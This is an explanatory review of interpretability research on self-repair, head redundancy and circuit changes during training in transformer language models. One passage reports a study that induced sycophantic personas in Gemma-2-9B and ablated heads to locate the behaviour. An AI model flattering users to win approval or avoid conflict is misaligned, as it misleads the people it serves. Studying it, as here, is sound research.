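Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, because heads often write in the same direction as other components. For one last-layer head in Pythia 160M, S/S′ was above one, meaning the stream got shorter, on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. These percentages are probably inflated because the selected tokens are ones where the head strongly supports the right answer, and other components tend to support it there too.

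Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. To get a usable average, they had to clip each token's value to between 0% and 100%, and they warn that the result is only a rough indication. In places they also describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Even at that size, LayerNorm rescaling can't explain why a model keeps giving the right answer. Apart from constant bias terms, it multiplies every logit by the same factor. A logit difference of +1.00 becomes +1.02 and one of −1.00 becomes −1.02, so the higher-scoring answer stays ahead. Rescaling can hide a drop in the correct token's logit, but it can't restore the correct answer once removing a head has put another token ahead.

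### Neurons that stop subtracting

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons. They ablated L10H11, a head just before the final MLP in Pythia 160M, and picked the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most. On many of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model, and it lowered that logit less after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure.

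A few neurons often account for a large share of this compensation. In Llama 7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active neuron offset at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Different neurons compensate on different text. In the Pythia example, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

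### Was the opposition there all along?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. In October 2026, a team at Lexsi Labs proposed one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that later components already subtract from the answer in proportion to the signal they receive. Removing an earlier component's signal therefore also removes the subtraction it caused, without anything having to switch on in response.

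An ordinary ablation compares only two states, intact and ablated, so a component that suddenly switches on can look the same as one that responds gradually. The team varied the signal in steps to tell them apart. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, they found one or two main neurons for the task. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner statement cut the model's margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53% to 57%.

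They express every possible value of a main neuron as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter sets, m is the average of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting it to 2 on the true statement is a dose of 0. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −2 and takes the neuron well past its value on the false statement.

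At each dose the team measured how much 81 later components helped or hurt the right verdict. These were mostly neurons, along with parts of the outputs of attention heads and MLPs, and the team had chosen them because their weights linked them to words for truth or falsity. They fitted a straight line to each:

contribution = a + b × dose

For one Mistral neuron, a is −0.39 and b is −0.40, so it lowers the margin by about 0.8 in the intact model, lowers it by about 0.4 when the signal is removed, and has almost no effect when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who removed the signal would record 0.4 of repair, even though the neuron lowers the margin of the right verdict both with and without the signal.

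The slope b was reliably nonzero for 68 of the 81 components. It was negative for 52, which the paper calls counterweights, and positive for 16. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at +½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. The size of the slope correlated with how closely the later component's input weights matched the main neuron's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This supports the idea that the response reflects connections already in the trained model.

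The team then applied the method to the IOI circuit, varying the signal from the name movers L9H6 and L9H9. Of the ten later-layer heads they tested, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five backup name movers had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, and the team could not detect a slope for two others.

### How far this replaces active repair

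The experiment makes it unlikely that most of these components stay idle until the main signal fails. It also suggests that repair looked so noisy to Rushing and Nanda because the same ablation method perturbs a head by a different amount on each prompt. For example, mean ablation took L9H6 beyond the range between its two natural values in 40% of the sentence pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9.

But a negative slope shows only that a component's contribution rises as the signal weakens, not that the component was opposing the answer. If the intercept a is +0.4 and the slope b is −0.4, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and +0.4 once the signal is gone. A backup head behaves the same way, except that this component's contribution grows gradually. One part of an attention head in the Llama model has this pattern, with a at only +0.002 and b at −0.002, and the paper counts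 it as a counterweight. L10H0 also counts as one, although Wang and colleagues had identified it as a name mover because it supports the right name in the intact model.

The distinction between a fixed connection and an active response is also less sharp than it sounds. A model's weights don't change during an ablation, so every response to one is in some sense already there. The team tested the shape of the response, and a smooth curve with a quadratic term predicted the responses at held-out doses much better than a straight line did, although the bend was slight. The team also accepts that some components elsewhere might truly switch on.

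These components restore an uncertain share of the lost verdict. In one of the paper's calculations, they restore 6% to 11% in three instruction-tuned models and 11% to 27% in their base versions. In another, a single Gemma neuron restores 17% on true statements and 25% on false ones, which is hard to reconcile with the lower range. LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because the paper's team replaced the signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, so they had less reason to expect the residual stream to shrink.

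The fixed-opposition account is therefore convincing for L10H7 and for many of the neurons, whose opposition weakens when the head is removed. The account still leaves room for backup name movers, but it suggests that their response is graded, and most of their measured slopes are small.

### Small losses and large ones

Repair could explain the central puzzle if it covered a small loss but failed for a large one. Repair in proportion to the loss would not do this, because it would restore the same share of any loss. Suppose six heads in one layer each add 1.0 to the logit difference, which is +2.5 in the intact model, and later components restore 70% of what is lost. The table compares this with a case in which those components can restore at most 1.4 in total.

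| Heads removed | Direct loss | Logit difference, repair without a limit | Logit difference, repair limited to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| 4 | 4 | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 6 | +0.7 | −2.1 |

If the repair has no limit, each removal causes a loss of 0.3 no matter how many heads have already been removed. The losses are then additive, and every head looks 70% less important than its direct effect suggests. The three main name movers in GPT-2 small are close to this pattern, because their effects looked additive even though backup heads were masking much of the loss.

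If other components can make up for only a limited amount of the loss, the first two removals might do 0.3 of damage each and later ones 1.0 each. Removing all six heads would then do 4.6 of damage, although the damage from removing each head on its own adds up to only 1.8. Even a continuous measure would therefore show little effect from removing a few heads and a much larger one from removing them all.

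Repair could also fail because a large ablation removes the components that perform it. This can't happen among heads in the same layer, which don't respond to one another, but it can when an experimenter removes heads from several layers. The ablation could also destroy the information that the repair depends on. Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to move names. The two groups seem to respond to the same input, so an ablation in an earlier layer that destroys this input should disable both.

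Evidence is mixed on whether compensation has a limit. In Chinchilla 7B, compensation at middle layers was roughly proportional to the removed layer's direct effect, which varied from prompt to prompt, with no sign of a limit within the range observed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, most components' responses stopped being linear beyond a dose of −1 and began to level off, which suggests a limit. But the overall verdict did not collapse faster there. As two Gemma neurons were pushed further in equal steps, the margin on true statements fell by 2.85, 2.38, 1.09 and then 0.54. In Llama, the drops grew slightly, from 2.07 to 2.70.

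Disturbing two main neurons together also gave mixed results. In Gemma, at a dose of −1, the average response of the opposing components was 0.34 for one neuron, 0.13 for the other and 0.43 for both together, slightly less than the sum. In Mistral, the response to both exceeded the sum at the smaller doses. Neither team removed increasing numbers of heads from a single layer and measured the share restored each time, so these results do not show whether, or at what point, repair within a layer would stop.

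## What happens in trained models when a few heads, or a whole layer of heads, are removed?

Early experiments suggested that trained models could do without most of their attention heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and in a model that translates English into French. The translation model has an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the French one. When they removed the encoder's 96 self-attention heads one at a time, only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it.

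They then removed all but one head from a single layer, repeating the test with each head as the one kept. For each layer of the translation model, the table gives the best result as a change in BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The intact model scored 36.05.

| Type of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
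| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Decoder attention to the encoder | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

In most layers of the translation model, one head was enough. The clear exception was the last layer in which the decoder attends to the encoder, where keeping only the best head lowered the model's score by more than a third. The decoder gets all its information about the English sentence through this type of attention, which may be why it depends on more heads there. In BERT, reducing any one layer to a single head lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

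These figures somewhat overstate how well a single head does, because Michel and colleagues chose the best of 16 on the same sentences they used to score it. When they chose the head on one set of sentences and scored it on another, half of the translation model's layers did significantly worse, and the loss in the exceptional layer grew to 18.89. They also report no result for a layer with all its heads removed, so when one head is enough, we can't tell whether it replaces all 16 or the layer contributed little in the first place.

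Testing one layer at a time also doesn't show what happens when several layers lose heads together. In BERT, the accuracy losses from cutting each layer to its best head add up to only about 3.3 percentage points. If the layers were independent, removing 132 of the model's 144 heads this way would lower accuracy by about that much. But when Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model, starting with those they estimated to be least important, accuracy dropped sharply once about 40% were gone. The translation model could lose only about 20%. Removing heads from several layers together therefore seems to do more harm than the separate effects would suggest.

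### Four heads in a small model

Xu's small code-word model allows a more direct comparison of single and joint removals. These are the full results for its four first-layer circuit heads after 4,000 training steps.

| First-layer heads removed | Recall accuracy | Damage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | – |
| Head 3 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| Head 6 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| Head 14 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
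| Head 15 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 |

The damage from removing each of the four heads alone adds up to 36.6 points, while removing all four together does 69.2 points of damage. Nearly half of the joint damage therefore appears only when several of the heads are missing. Removing either of two control sets from the same layer did no more than 1.2 points of damage.

The attention patterns suggest that the four heads do the same job. When the model must give the code word, each of them puts 14% to 27% of its attention on the place where the word first appeared. No other head in the layer puts more than about 6% there.

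This is good evidence that the heads overlap, but it doesn't show that any of them is a true backup. Xu measured accuracy, not the logit difference, so the heads could be additive.

Removing the control heads had no effect on the ordinary test, but these heads can also affect recall. On a harder version of the test, with longer gaps and distracting words, the intact model recalled only 22.1% of the code words. Removing control heads 0, 1, 5 and 7 raised that to 34.0%.

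The joint effect persists at the other stages of training that Xu tested:

| Training step | Intact model | Four heads removed | All 16 first-layer heads removed | All 32 heads of the last two layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98.2% | 39.6% | 13.5% | 98.2% |
| 4,000 | 84.3% | 15.1% | 12.9% | 82.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 17.3% | Not reported | 94.1% |

The table shows that the group mattered throughout training. Xu gives single-head results only for step 4,000, though, so we can't tell whether head 3 was always dispensable or became so.

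### Why removing a whole layer is hard to interpret

At step 4,000, removing the whole first layer lowers recall by 71.4 points, only 2.2 more than removing the four heads. It also raises error on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96 nats, equivalent to going from about 5.5 equally likely next tokens to about 53. A model damaged that badly might fail at many tasks, so the whole-layer result alone wouldn't show whether the removed heads had a specific role in recall, or whether four of them or all 16 were responsible for the drop.

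Removing just the four circuit heads raises the error on ordinary text by 0.12, close to the 0.10 from removing heads 0, 1, 5 and 7, but only removing the circuit heads affects recall. This comparison is much stronger evidence linking those heads to the task than the whole-layer result.

The experiment doesn't quite establish Xu's conclusion that the other 12 heads contribute essentially nothing to recall. Removing the four heads already brings accuracy close to the 12.9% that remains with no first-layer heads, so removing the other 12 as well could hardly lower it further. Removing those 12 and keeping the four would be more informative.

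A large error on ordinary text is a warning that recall may have failed for general reasons, but it doesn't prove that it did. At step 800, the intact model recalled 98.2% of the code words even though its error on ordinary text was still high, at 3.47.

Removing many heads can also leave a behaviour largely intact. Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers of Xu's model left recall at 94.1% at step 10,000. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports a similar result in Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers questions by choosing among options. Each option has a name and a description. The researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the name instead of the description. One version of Laya followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions. Mean-ablating all 16 heads in any one of the 28 layers never brought that rate below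 54.7%.

The effect of ablating a whole layer is also a poor guide to the effect of ablating a few heads. Jain and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-2-9B three personas that made it agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They removed ten selected heads and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The changes were 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.7%, respectively, of the effect of ablating the full layer. The researchers conclude that the computation behind sycophancy is widely distributed.

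That may be right, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. The measure counts any change in the model's predictions, whether or not it makes the model less sycophantic, so an ablation that badly damages the model gets a very high score. Elsewhere in the study, the full-layer comparison zeroes the layer's entire output, which is much harsher than removing only its attention heads. If the same is true here, ten heads would look unimportant even if they were responsible for most of the sycophancy. Jain and colleagues also don't report the effect of removing ten random heads for comparison.

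In this study, removing the six highest-priority heads together had almost no effect for two of the three personas, doing about as much damage as removing an average one of them alone. Removing the group of ten did 12 to 22 times as much damage as removing the six. Assuming that the ten include the six, much of this increase comes from the four extra heads, each of which did about two to three times as much damage when removed alone as an average one of the six.

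### Five heads, large groups and random groups

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* compares small and large ablations in six models on the same task, predicting a block of 128 random tokens the second time it appears. The paper measures the induction gain, which is how much lower the model's prediction error is on the block's second appearance than on its first.

The study first picked the five heads in each model with the strongest induction attention pattern. It then grouped all the heads using only the model's weights, by measuring how closely one head's write directions match a later head's read directions. In each model, it mean-ablated the group with the most induction heads.

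| Model | Heads in the group | Gain lost: five induction heads | Gain lost: whole group | Gain lost: random heads, same layers | Gain lost: random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
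| Pythia 160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The five heads with the clearest induction pattern never account for a model's whole induction ability, and in two models they seem to account for almost none of it. The most convincing example is GPT-2 medium, where removing a group of 47 heads eliminates nearly all of the gain, while removing 47 random heads from the same layers eliminates about 2%.

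The figures for the five heads are low partly because of how the effect is measured. In GPT-2 medium, removing them raises the average error on the repeated block from 0.20 to 0.62. This increase is small compared with the total gain of 12.4, but it means the typical probability of the right token falls from about 82% to about 54%. The five heads evidently matter in the intact model, even though the model can still largely copy without them.

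In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers eliminates 97.1% of the gain, so the 101.3% lost with the chosen group is weak evidence about those particular heads. The study treats this model as a caveat. GPT-2 large has a milder version of this problem. With its group of 184 heads removed, the model predicts the repeated block worse than the first one, which is how the share of the gain lost can exceed 100%. Its error on ordinary text also rises by 4.8, more than twice the rise from removing the entire first layer of Xu's model. In GPT-2 small, the error rises by only 0.51, so general damage is a much less likely explanation for the lost gain.

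For GPT-2 small, the study also divided the group of 30 into parts:

| Heads removed | Number | Gain lost | Rise in error on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| A previous-token head, L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| The other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the 24 others | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

Removing L4H11 and the 24 other heads separately does a total of 15.4% damage, while removing them together does 72.9%. Parallel backups would show the same kind of large positive interaction. One plausible explanation is that some of the 24 also carry information about the previous token, so copying fails only when L4H11 is missing too. The study didn't test which of the 24 are responsible.

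The five induction heads interact with the other 25 in the opposite way. The losses from removing each group separately, 60.8% and 72.9%, add up to far more than the 94.7% lost when all 30 are removed. This is partly because the loss can't go much above 100% unless the model starts doing worse on repeated text. But it also fits a serial arrangement, in which the induction heads need information that the other heads supply. The circuit therefore seems to have redundancy within a stage and dependence between stages, which a single number for the whole group would not show.

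### How much random groups vary

Comparing chosen heads with a single random group can mislead, because results vary between random groups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* compared the 24 chosen heads in GPT-2 small with five random sets from the same layers. Removing the chosen heads destroyed 13.5% of the gain. Removing the median random set destroyed 5.6%, but removing one of the others destroyed 36.1%, possibly because it happened to include some important heads.

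Removing random heads can also improve performance. Xu tested Pythia 1B on 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each with one pair to copy. The intact model got 4.05% right. In one experiment, removing a random set of heads from the layers that contain the induction circuit raised this to 36.05%. Eight more random sets gave results from 0.65% to 28.30%, with an average of about 8%. Xu looked for a consistent cause but couldn't find one.

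In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, removing each of eight random sets of heads gave results between 0.75% and 1.95%, close to the intact model's 1.00%. A single random set would have been a fair comparison in this model but a very bad one in Pythia 1B.

### Heads that also do other work

Heads chosen for their effect on one behaviour may also affect others. Khan and colleagues ranked all 448 heads of Laya by how much each one pushed the model towards following option names. They used two sets of options for the ranking and tested it on two others, where the model followed the name 75.0% of the time.

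| Intervention | Follows the misplaced name | Accuracy with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Remove the top 10 heads | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Remove the top 40 heads | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Remove the top 80 heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Remove 80 random heads | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| Block attention to option names in four middle layers | 19.4% | 90.0% |

In the ranking tests, removing any single head changed the name-following rate by at most 8.8 points, and even removing the top ten together had little effect. Removing the top 80 reduced name-following much more than removing 80 random heads, so the ranking did identify heads that matter for this behaviour. But it also cut accuracy on ordinary questions by more than half, so these heads evidently matter for other tasks too. Some of the drop in name-following could come from the model becoming worse at choosing options of any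 kind.

The experiment in the last row of the table avoids most of this problem. Each option's score comes from a marker token placed before the option. Khan and colleagues stopped these markers from attending to their own option's name in four of the 28 layers, but left the heads in those layers otherwise intact. This reduced name-following more than removing 80 heads did, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The behaviour depended on a narrow set of connections spread over many heads, so removing whole heads was an imprecise test of it.

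### When one head is not one head

The number of heads that a behaviour depends on also seems to vary with the model's architecture. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. It ranked the heads for each task and removed them in order until performance had fallen by 80%.

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
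| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction | No working circuit, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all three models in a family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

(For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the study's text gives eight removals for factual recall instead of one.) These numbers are upper limits on the fewest heads whose removal would destroy an ability, because a different order of removal might have needed fewer.

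Venkatesh attributes the contrast to how the models organise attention. In Pythia, each head computes its own keys, which determine how much attention a position receives, and its own values, which carry the information the head copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs by having several heads share one set of keys and values.

But because heads in Qwen2.5 share values, removing one set of values disables every head that uses it. For indirect object identification, one removal disables six or seven heads, so Qwen2.5 doesn't need fewer heads removed than Pythia, which loses two to five. On induction, the six removals could disable as many as 36 heads in the 1.5B model and 42 in the 7B model, compared with 22 and 28 in Pythia. The gap in factual recall is too large for sharing to explain.

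General damage is another possible explanation for the Qwen2.5 results. In the two larger models, the critical heads for both indirect object identification and factual recall are in the first layer and, according to the head numbers Venkatesh reports, belong to the same shared set. If removing one set of values ruins two different tasks, those values may matter for processing text in general. Venkatesh argues against this because removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm. But a middle-layer head is a poor comparison for one in the first layer, and the study doesn't report the effect on ordinary text.

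Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods. To isolate the effect of sharing, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

### Differences within one architecture

The choice of test questions can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Venkatesh tested Pythia 6.9B on the 357 facts it knew, and separately on the 84 easier facts that all three Pythia models knew. Removing four heads was enough to cut accuracy by 80% on the larger set, but the same drop on the smaller set required removing 93.

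Venkatesh takes this as a sign that Pythia's circuits shift with the difficulty of the question. The top-ranked head did change between the two sets, which supports that view. But the model's margin for the right answer was also wider on the easier facts, with an average logit gap of 1.10 compared with 0.65. That alone could raise the number of heads that have to be removed. In Pythia 1.4B, the margin was also wider on the easier facts, and the number of heads rose from 36 to 50.

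Models of similar size can also differ in how many heads must be removed to reduce accuracy on the same task. Xu removed heads in order of how strongly they showed the induction attention pattern. In OLMo 1B, removing two heads lowered copying accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%, and removing more made no further difference. In Pythia 1B, it took six removals to reach the same level and 11 to reach zero. The smaller Pythia 410M also took 11 to reach zero. Accuracy was very low even before any heads were removed, and 1.00% of 2,000 sequences is only 20 correct answers, so the exact head counts are less certain than the broad difference between models.

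The same architecture trained on the same task can end up with different circuits. Xu trained the small recall model six times from different random starting points. In every run except the one with the four first-layer heads, the heads that stood out during training were in the last three layers.

In one of those runs, recall was 52.6% after 2,000 steps. Removing the four late-layer heads that stood out lowered it to 27.3%, while removing a random set from the same layers left it at 51.8%. Removing first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15, the ones that mattered in the other run, lowered it to 25.1%. Xu infers that both runs use these four first-layer heads and that this one also uses some late-layer heads.

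That inference needs another control. Head numbers have no fixed meaning across separately trained models, so there is no obvious reason for head 3 to do the same job in both. Xu does not report removing a random set of first-layer heads in the second run, and removing any four of them might have done similar harm. Xu also reports no result for removing the early and late heads together, which would help to show whether they support recall in parallel or whether the late heads depend on the early ones.

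## Does a behaviour need fewer or more components as training goes on?

Experiments have found both increases and decreases. In some models, a behaviour depends on each of its heads early in training but survives the loss of any single head by the end. In others, the group of components that produces a behaviour shrinks while the model's performance stays about the same. Part of the conflict arises because researchers may count either the fewest components that can produce a behaviour or the fewest whose removal destroys it.

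### Copying becomes harder to destroy

The most direct evidence that redundancy grows comes from the four sizes of Pythia model that Dong tested. In the smallest model, just after copying appeared, two heads were each necessary for copying. A model with 160 million parameters also had two such heads, but the fully trained models with 410 million and one billion parameters had none. The smallest set of heads whose removal destroyed copying grew from one or two in the small or early models to three in the large, late ones.

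The ablations worked, since removing a head that Dong had identified as necessary left a median of 5% of the model's copying ability, while removing a random other head left 99% to 102%. Dong concludes that by the end of training, copying has spread across interchangeable duplicates of the original heads.

The comparison mixes training with size, though. The counts of one or two come from models that were smaller, earlier in training, or both, so either difference could have produced the increase to three. Having more heads is probably not the whole explanation, since neither Pythia 1B, with only 128 heads, nor Pythia 410M, with 384, ended up with a head that was necessary on its own. To show that training is responsible, we would need to find the smallest set of heads whose removal destroys the behaviour, in the same model at both checkpoints.

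Accuracy may also hide the contributions of additive heads if the final models prefer the right token by a large margin. Dong had this problem in a broader experiment and measured the margin instead in six cases where accuracy had reached 100%. However, the copying result at the final checkpoint is still measured by accuracy.

The wider experiment covered seven abilities, including copying, counting and indirect object identification, in three Pythia models at five checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000. In 32 combinations of ability, model and checkpoint, the model had the ability and at least two heads were individually necessary. If K heads each supplied an equal share, removing one would leave 1 − 1/K of the ability, which is 50% for two heads and 83% for six. In all 32 cases, removing one head left less than 1 − 1/K, with a median of 16.7%. Early in training, many circuits therefore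 lose most of their function when any one of these heads is removed.

This doesn't show that newly formed circuits generally lack backup heads. Fewer than a third of the combinations qualified, and a circuit with a backup for every head could not have qualified, because none of its heads would have been individually necessary. The low median also results partly from Dong's criterion, which counted a head as necessary only if removing it destroyed the ability.

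### A circuit that stops being necessary in OLMo-2-1B

A second possible sign of redundancy appears very late in the training of OLMo-2-1B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) follows this model through ten checkpoints. Eight come from its main training run of about four trillion tokens, and two come from separate annealing runs, each of which continued from the main run with about 51 billion tokens of curated text and a falling learning rate.

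At each checkpoint, they estimated how much each of the model's 272 heads and MLPs mattered to individual IOI sentences. They took the top 30% for each sentence, and kept the components that appeared for at least 95% of the sentences. They then zeroed this set, and compared the result with zeroing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

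This differs from the necessity score used earlier, which compares the ablated model only with the intact one. The circuit's necessity was between 50% and 70% from nine billion tokens to the end of the main run, and between 9% and 13% after annealing.

New backups could explain this drop, since removing the old circuit would do less harm if other components learned to complete the sentences during annealing. But Li and Subramani don't attribute the drop to redundancy, and the score could also have fallen because the random removals became more harmful. Suppose accuracy starts at 100%, and falls to 20% without the circuit and 80% without the random set. Necessity is then 60%. If removing the random set later lowers accuracy to 30% and nothing else changes, necessity falls to 10%, even though removing the circuit does as much harm as before.

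Removing random components greatly reduced the annealed models' accuracy on another task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Accuracy was 93% to 98% in the intact models, 38% to 63% without a random set of components, and 28% to 30% without the circuit.

The selected components may also have become less representative of how the model does the task. Using a stricter selection of the top 10% of components, Li and Subramani measured the share of each sentence's circuit made up of components common to nearly all the sentences. On IOI, this share was 19% to 26% for most of the main run and 7% after annealing. If the model had come to use different components for different sentences, a set common to all of them would leave out much of what it used for each one.

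The timing also makes this a poor test of whether longer training adds backups. Annealing added only a little over 1% to the number of training tokens, but it changed both the data and the learning rate. One of those changes probably caused the drop, rather than the extra training itself.

### Agreement circuits become more compact

The best evidence in the other direction comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), which stud ​ies how Pythia 1B and ten separately trained versions of Pythia 410M make a verb agree with its subject. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The paper's main measure is the agreement gap, the average logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's.

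The models learned this early and then changed little on either measure.

| | Accuracy, step 2,000 | Accuracy, step 143,000 | Gap, step 2,000 | Gap, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 99.0% | 94.8% | 3.21 | 3.48 |
| Pythia 410M (median of ten) | 96.9% | 91.7% | 3.35 | 3.39 |

To see whether the circuit had also stopped changing, Yao and colleagues studied the MLP neurons active at the subject noun. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each one seemed to support the right verb, then looked for the smallest k for which the top k neurons together passed two tests. For necessity, replacing their outputs with averages had to shrink the agreement gap by at least half. For sufficiency, replacing their outputs with those from the matching sentence with the other subject ("The key to the cabinet") had to move the gap at least halfway to that sentence's value.

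In most of the models, the number of neurons needed for agreement fell after the model had learned it, then levelled off around the middle of training. The decline wasn't steady. Pythia 1B needed 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These figures are estimates, because the researchers tested only sets whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them. A core group of neurons stayed in the set while others entered and left. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were already in the set at step 8,000, 20 of them were in it at step 50,000, and 18 were in the final set.

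In two of the Pythia 410M runs, circuits went against the trend and grew sharply at steps 83,000 and 123,000, when training error also spiked. This makes it harder to assume that circuits shrink automatically with more training steps.

Yao and colleagues then built a very small circuit for the final checkpoint of Pythia 1B. They started with 21 neurons, some of which they picked by hand, and dropped three whose removal made little difference. The remaining 18 neurons and a single attention head do nearly as well as the same head with all the MLP neurons in the relevant layers and positions, which is about 6,000 times as many neurons.

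| Components replaced | Gap after averaging | Necessity | Gap after swapping | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 neurons and one head | +0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| All neurons in scope and the head | +0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |
| The head alone | +1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |

This result describes only one checkpoint. No one built an equivalent circuit for step 2,000, so the evidence that the circuit shrank comes from the neuron counts. The number of heads was small throughout training. Early on, two heads carried nearly all of the information about the subject. Later, a different head carried most of it, and one of the original two still contributed a little.

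In the intact model, the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. With the main head averaged out, it is still about three times as likely, so an experimenter who counted only correct answers could find little damage after removing a head that carries two thirds of the signal. When all the neurons in scope are averaged out along with the head, the right verb remains about 1.8 times as likely. Other routes must supply this remaining preference, and Yao and colleagues point to a second head and to neurons active at the preposition. These experiments don't show whether those routes contribute more when the main one is missing.

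### Fewer components and more overlap at once

The smallest set of components sufficient for a behaviour can shrink while heads in the same model become more redundant. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests how Pythia 1B completes nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, a closing bracket has to be ")". The paper measures the contrast, the logit of the right closing bracket minus that of a wrong one.

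At five checkpoints, components were restored to an ablated model one at a time, chosen greedily, until it recovered 80% of the intact model's contrast. The model has 144 components: 128 heads and 16 whole MLPs.

| Training step | Components restored |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 |
| 4,000 | 22 |
| 16,000 | 16 |
| 32,000 | 17 |
| 143,000 | 13 |

The number of sufficient components nearly halves, but this count can leave out backups and components that work against the right answer. The last three MLPs work against it in the final model, where removing the answer-related part of any one of them raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Without them, 13 components may be enough to reach a contrast that takes more components in the intact model. Unlike agreement, this skill was still improving for much of training, so the early and late counts are for different levels of performance.

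Ji and colleagues also zeroed the eight heads of the first layer, one at a time and together, at checkpoints throughout training. The table shows how much each kind of removal lowered the contrast. A negative number means the contrast rose.

| Training step | All eight heads removed | Sum of eight single removals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 1.46 |
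| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 2.72 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 0.23 |

At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together lowers the contrast by 2.80, from 3.55 in the intact model. The effects of removing them one at a time add up to only 0.46, even when we ignore their signs, so helpful and harmful heads cancelling each other out can't explain the difference. By the end of training, the intact contrast is almost the same, at 3.54, but most of the interaction has disappeared, and the single removals account for about 85% of the joint drop.

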